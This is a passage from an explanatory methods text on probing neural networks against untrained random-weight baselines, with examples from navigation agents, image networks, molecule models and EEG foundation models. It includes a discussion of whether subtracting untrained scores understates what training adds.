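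This reading seems right, and a ceiling does not explain the scores, since 0.58 leaves plenty of room for improvement. All the probed properties follow directly from the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input. Simple counts of atoms and groups, without a network, predicted drug-likeness with an R² of 0.612. The network was trained to choose the next building step, which no probe tested.

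The study used one random network. The spread of ±0.016 comes from refitting the probes, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change with different random weights. Still, a second random network would have to score far lower to indicate a large effect of training.

An extra check tested the probes on molecules whose core structures did not occur in the probes' training data. The score for the simple counts fell to 0.568, while the trained network's score hardly changed, so the network was now ahead by 0.019. A S and colleagues warn against taking this lead as evidence that the network learned chemistry that generalises, because the untrained network, which they did not run on this harder split, may be just as robust.

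The team had also lost the trained network and kept only its recorded activity. They could still run the control because it needs the architecture and the inputs but not the trained weights. A reader who doubts a published probing result can often run the same control if the paper's recordings are available.

A high untrained score also limits how large the gap can be. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) applies the same control to networks that classify particle tracks from a time projection chamber, a type of particle detector. In all 16 combinations of architecture and task, going from a constant answer to a linear probe on random features improved the score more than training the encoder afterwards did. Training helped the ResNet more consistently than the PointNet-style network, which often had a strong random baseline and so had less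 room to improve. The PointNet-style network's smaller gap therefore does not mean that it learned less.

#### What to test next

If the trained and random networks both score near the maximum, learning curves or description length can still distinguish them. If their scores are equal but moderate, as with drug-likeness, a different probe target will usually be more informative. The new target should be something that the task requires and the input doesn't already supply.

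In PointNav, the sensor gives the straight-line distance to the target, so almost any network will pass it on. The length of the walk around walls and furniture is different, because the agent has to infer it. A researcher can probe for the ratio of the two:

detour = walking distance / straight-line distance

The detour is the walking distance divided by the distance read from the sensor. It is 1 when the way is clear and 3 when the agent must walk three times the sensor distance. Dividing removes the part of the walking distance that comes directly from the sensor. If a probe can predict the detour only from the trained agent's memory, training has added spatial information that a probe for plain distance would have missed.

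### Both networks score low

Two low scores show only that this probe could not read the fact from this part of either network with this amount of data. The agent may still have the information, either in a form that the probe cannot read or in another part of the network. Braun repeats a warning from the probing literature that a negative result shows only that a linear probe failed at the chosen point.

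A probe can fail because the information is present in a form it cannot extract. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which keeps all the information about its topic even though a simple classifier will find none of it. A recurrent memory is not expected to encrypt anything, but it can mix a fact with so many others that a linear probe fails. Training a nonlinear probe on the same states tests for this.

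The choice of layer can matter just as much. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed an untrained AlexNet, an image network, for the shape and texture of large letters made up of small ones. From the last convolutional layer, the probe identified each with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Accuracy fell in the later, fully connected layers, so probing only near the output would have underestimated how much shape and texture information the network holds. In a navigation agent, the other places to probe are the encoder's output, every layer of the recurrent memory and, for an LSTM, the cell state c_t as well as h_t.

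Before searching further, the researcher should check that the procedure can find anything. The agent's previous action is a good test if the agent receives it as an input, since even a randomly initialised memory should retain it. If the probe fails on that too, the labels may be misaligned by a step, or the recordings may come from the wrong layer. The researcher should also count the positive examples, because a probe for collisions has little to learn from if only 50 of 28,000 frames contain one.

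Behaviour is a stronger test than another probe. Suppose a probe fails to detect whether the agent has already searched the room on its left. The researcher can bring the agent to the same doorway along two recorded routes, one through that room and one that avoids it. Both routes should end with the same stretch, so that the current image and sensor readings match. Any difference in what the agent does at the doorway must then come from its recurrent state, the only thing that carries information from earlier steps. If its action probabilities differ consistently across many doorways, and it is less likely to enter the room when it has already searched it, the memory contains the information and the probe missed it. If they don't differ, the agent may still remember the room without acting on it.

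### The untrained network scores higher

The natural explanation for this outcome is that training discarded information the task does not need. Hermann and Lampinen observed this in image networks. They generated images of objects with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, in random combinations, and trained networks to classify one of these features. They then tested how well a linear probe could read all three. The classified feature became easier to read than in the untrained network, unless probe accuracy was already at the maximum. The other two became harder to read, though accuracy stayed above chance.

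The same architecture, with the same starting weights and similar images, retained colour information when it had to classify colour and lost some of it when it had to classify shape. Because only the task changed, this is strong evidence that the task caused the difference.

However, a loss does not prove that the fact was useless for the task. In another experiment, shape and colour each predicted the correct answer perfectly. After training, AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly, but shape was harder to read from two of its layers than before. Colour gave the network an easier way to get the same answer. Similarly, a PointNav agent might lose visual cues to its own movement because its position sensor makes them redundant.

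#### The EEG case and its rival explanations

Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, found a reversal that is much harder to interpret. The study probed REVE, a network pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of EEG (scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity). The probe had to distinguish healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, using 1,187 recordings from a Korean hospital. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.570 with the pretrained network and 0.667 with random weights (guessing gives 0.5).

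The reversal appeared with each of three random networks, with a difference of 9 to 10.3 points. Zare gives no p-value because the three runs reuse the same recordings. On two other tasks, the pretrained network was well ahead.

| Task | Input scale | Pretrained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | standardised | 0.793 | 0.691 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | standardised | 0.767 | 0.574 |
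| Healthy, mild impairment or dementia | volts, not standardised | 0.570 | 0.667 |

The middle column suggests that the scale of the inputs explains the result for the last diagnosis, though pretraining may instead have discarded something useful. EEG signals measure tens of microvolts, so in volts the network received numbers around 0.00001. A pretrained network has learned offsets that can outweigh such small inputs, while a new network's offsets often start at zero. Giving both networks standardised inputs for the Korean recordings would test this explanation. The tasks also differ in their patients and in how Zare summarised the network's output, so the pattern in three rows is only suggestive.

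Both networks produce 38,912 numbers per recording, so the number of dimensions does not directly explain the reversal. But the study kept only the first 50 principal components before fitting the probe, and the directions with the most variation need not be the ones related to the diagnosis. Pretraining may have moved the useful information into directions with less variation, which the compression then removed. Repeating the comparison with 20, 50, 200 and 500 components would show whether which network does better depends on the number kept.

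A poor choice of probe is less likely to be the cause, because the best of three probe types reached only 0.568 on the pretrained network in the study's main analysis of the same recordings. All three probes received the same 50 components, though, so this does not rule out the compression step.

Patients who appear more than once are another possible source. The dataset has no patient identifiers, and in one published split 65 of the 237 test recordings are outside the subset marked as free of overlap. If random features preserve more of the patterns specific to each patient, the probe can match a test recording to the same patient's training recordings and predict the same diagnosis. Running both networks on the subset without overlap would test this.

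Because so many explanations remain untested, the EEG result is weak evidence that pretraining discards information. It better supports checking the procedure when a reversal occurs. The same applies to the sighted agent of Wijmans and colleagues, whose untrained memory scored higher than the trained one on IoU but lower on class-balanced accuracy.

#### What to test next

For a navigation agent, the easy checks are to standardise each network's unit activations, repeat the comparison with another probe and another measure, and test more random initialisations. If the random network still scores higher than the trained one, probing the saved checkpoints will show whether the score declines as the agent learns.

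Changing the task is the most direct test of whether training discards information the task doesn't need. A researcher could train two agents from the same starting weights, one to find an object and stop, and the other to find it and then return to the start. If training discards unneeded information, only the first agent should lose information about the way back.

### The dispute over subtraction

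Researchers disagree about what a small training gap means. Some think it refutes the claim that the agent learned the fact. Others argue that a trained network can make good use of information its architecture already supplied, so subtracting the untrained score understates what the trained network represents.

#### The case for subtraction

A claim about learning is a claim about a difference between the network before and after training. If a probe gets the same score from both, the score would have looked the same had training taught the agent nothing about the fact. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

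P(L | s) / P(not L | s) = [P(s | L) / P(s | not L)] · [P(L) / P(not L)]

Here L is the claim that the agent learned the fact, and s is its probe score. If networks that have not learned the fact also produce s, the first bracket on the right is about 1, and the score barely changes the odds of L. A S and colleagues reason similarly when they decline to treat even near-perfect scores as a sign of learned chemistry.

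The formula also shows that a small gap does not refute L, because it leaves the odds of L unchanged rather than lowering them. The probe score is then not evidence for L, but the agent may still have learned to use the fact. The small gap refutes only the narrower claim that training made the fact easier to read.

#### The case against it

A trained network can use a feature even if a probe reads that feature equally well from an untrained network. The strongest example comes from Hermann and Lampinen, where a linear probe read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Training the network to classify colour can't improve on that accuracy, so the gap between the trained and untrained networks at this layer is zero, yet the trained network clearly uses colour to produce its output.

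When two features predicted the answer equally well, the trained networks represented colour better than shape and shape better than texture. Probe accuracy on untrained networks followed the same order. Training seems to build on features that are already easy to read. If navigation agents behave similarly, an agent is most likely to use the facts with the highest untrained scores, but subtracting untrained scores from trained ones gives those facts the smallest gaps.

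The formula needs the score expected from a trained agent that has not learned the fact. An untrained network may be a poor stand-in for that agent, because training can suppress features that the task doesn't need. Suppose an untrained network scores 0.80 and agents trained on tasks that don't need the fact score 0.60 (invented figures). An agent that stays at 0.80 has a gap of zero, even though it has retained something that other agents lose. It is uncertain how often this happens. In the experiment on tense, networks that could use tense scored almost the same as networks that could not.

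Hewitt and colleagues object to subtraction on formal grounds. Two networks can get the same score by reading different parts of a fact. An untrained PointNav memory may predict reachability behind the agent from the sensor, while the trained one predicts it ahead from images. Subtraction gives zero, although the trained memory contains something new. Their remedy, conditional probing, gives one probe both memory states side by side and the other only the untrained state, padded with zeros:

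conditional gap = score([untrained; trained]) − score([untrained; 0])

If each memory alone scores 0.30 and the two together score 0.50 (again, invented numbers), the ordinary gap is 0 and the conditional gap is 0.20. Hewitt and colleagues used word embeddings as their baseline, not a random network. For parts of speech in the language model ELMo, ordinary subtraction gave the second layer 0.16 bits of information beyond the embeddings, and conditional probing gave it 0.20. The first layer's estimate rose from 0.20 to 0.22, so the apparent difference between the layers halved, from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

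When the baseline is a random network, the researcher should also pair the untrained memory with a second untrained memory, because adding features can raise a probe's score even if those features are random. If that pair scores 0.34, training accounts for 0.16 of the 0.20 gain.

Conditional probing does not resolve the colour example, because the conditional gap is still zero when the trained network contains only information that was already in the untrained one. Comparing probe scores cannot show whether a network uses that information.

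#### What would decide a given case

Much of the disagreement goes away once a paper says which claim it is making, because different claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|
| Training made the fact easier to read | training gap over several random networks |
| The trained memory adds something to the untrained one | conditional gap, compared with a pair of untrained memories |
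| The agent's decisions depend on the fact | removal or steering in the trained agent |
| The agent only had to learn to read what the architecture supplies | performance of a policy trained on a frozen random memory |

In the last test, which deserves wider use, the researcher freezes a random GRU behind the agent's usual encoder and trains only the policy and value layers. If this agent navigates as well as the ordinary one, the random GRU already supplied enough information in a usable form. Norton's Pong agents are a partial precedent, since they learned well from a frozen random encoder once its input had been centred. Failure is harder to interpret, because a random GRU also loses information quickly, and the agent may have lacked something other than the fact in question.

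The conclusion can also differ between two kinds of information in the same agent. In iSEE, probes could decode both reachability and target distance from untrained PointNav networks. Removing units from a trained network showed that it depended on target distance, but gave no evidence that it depended on reachability.
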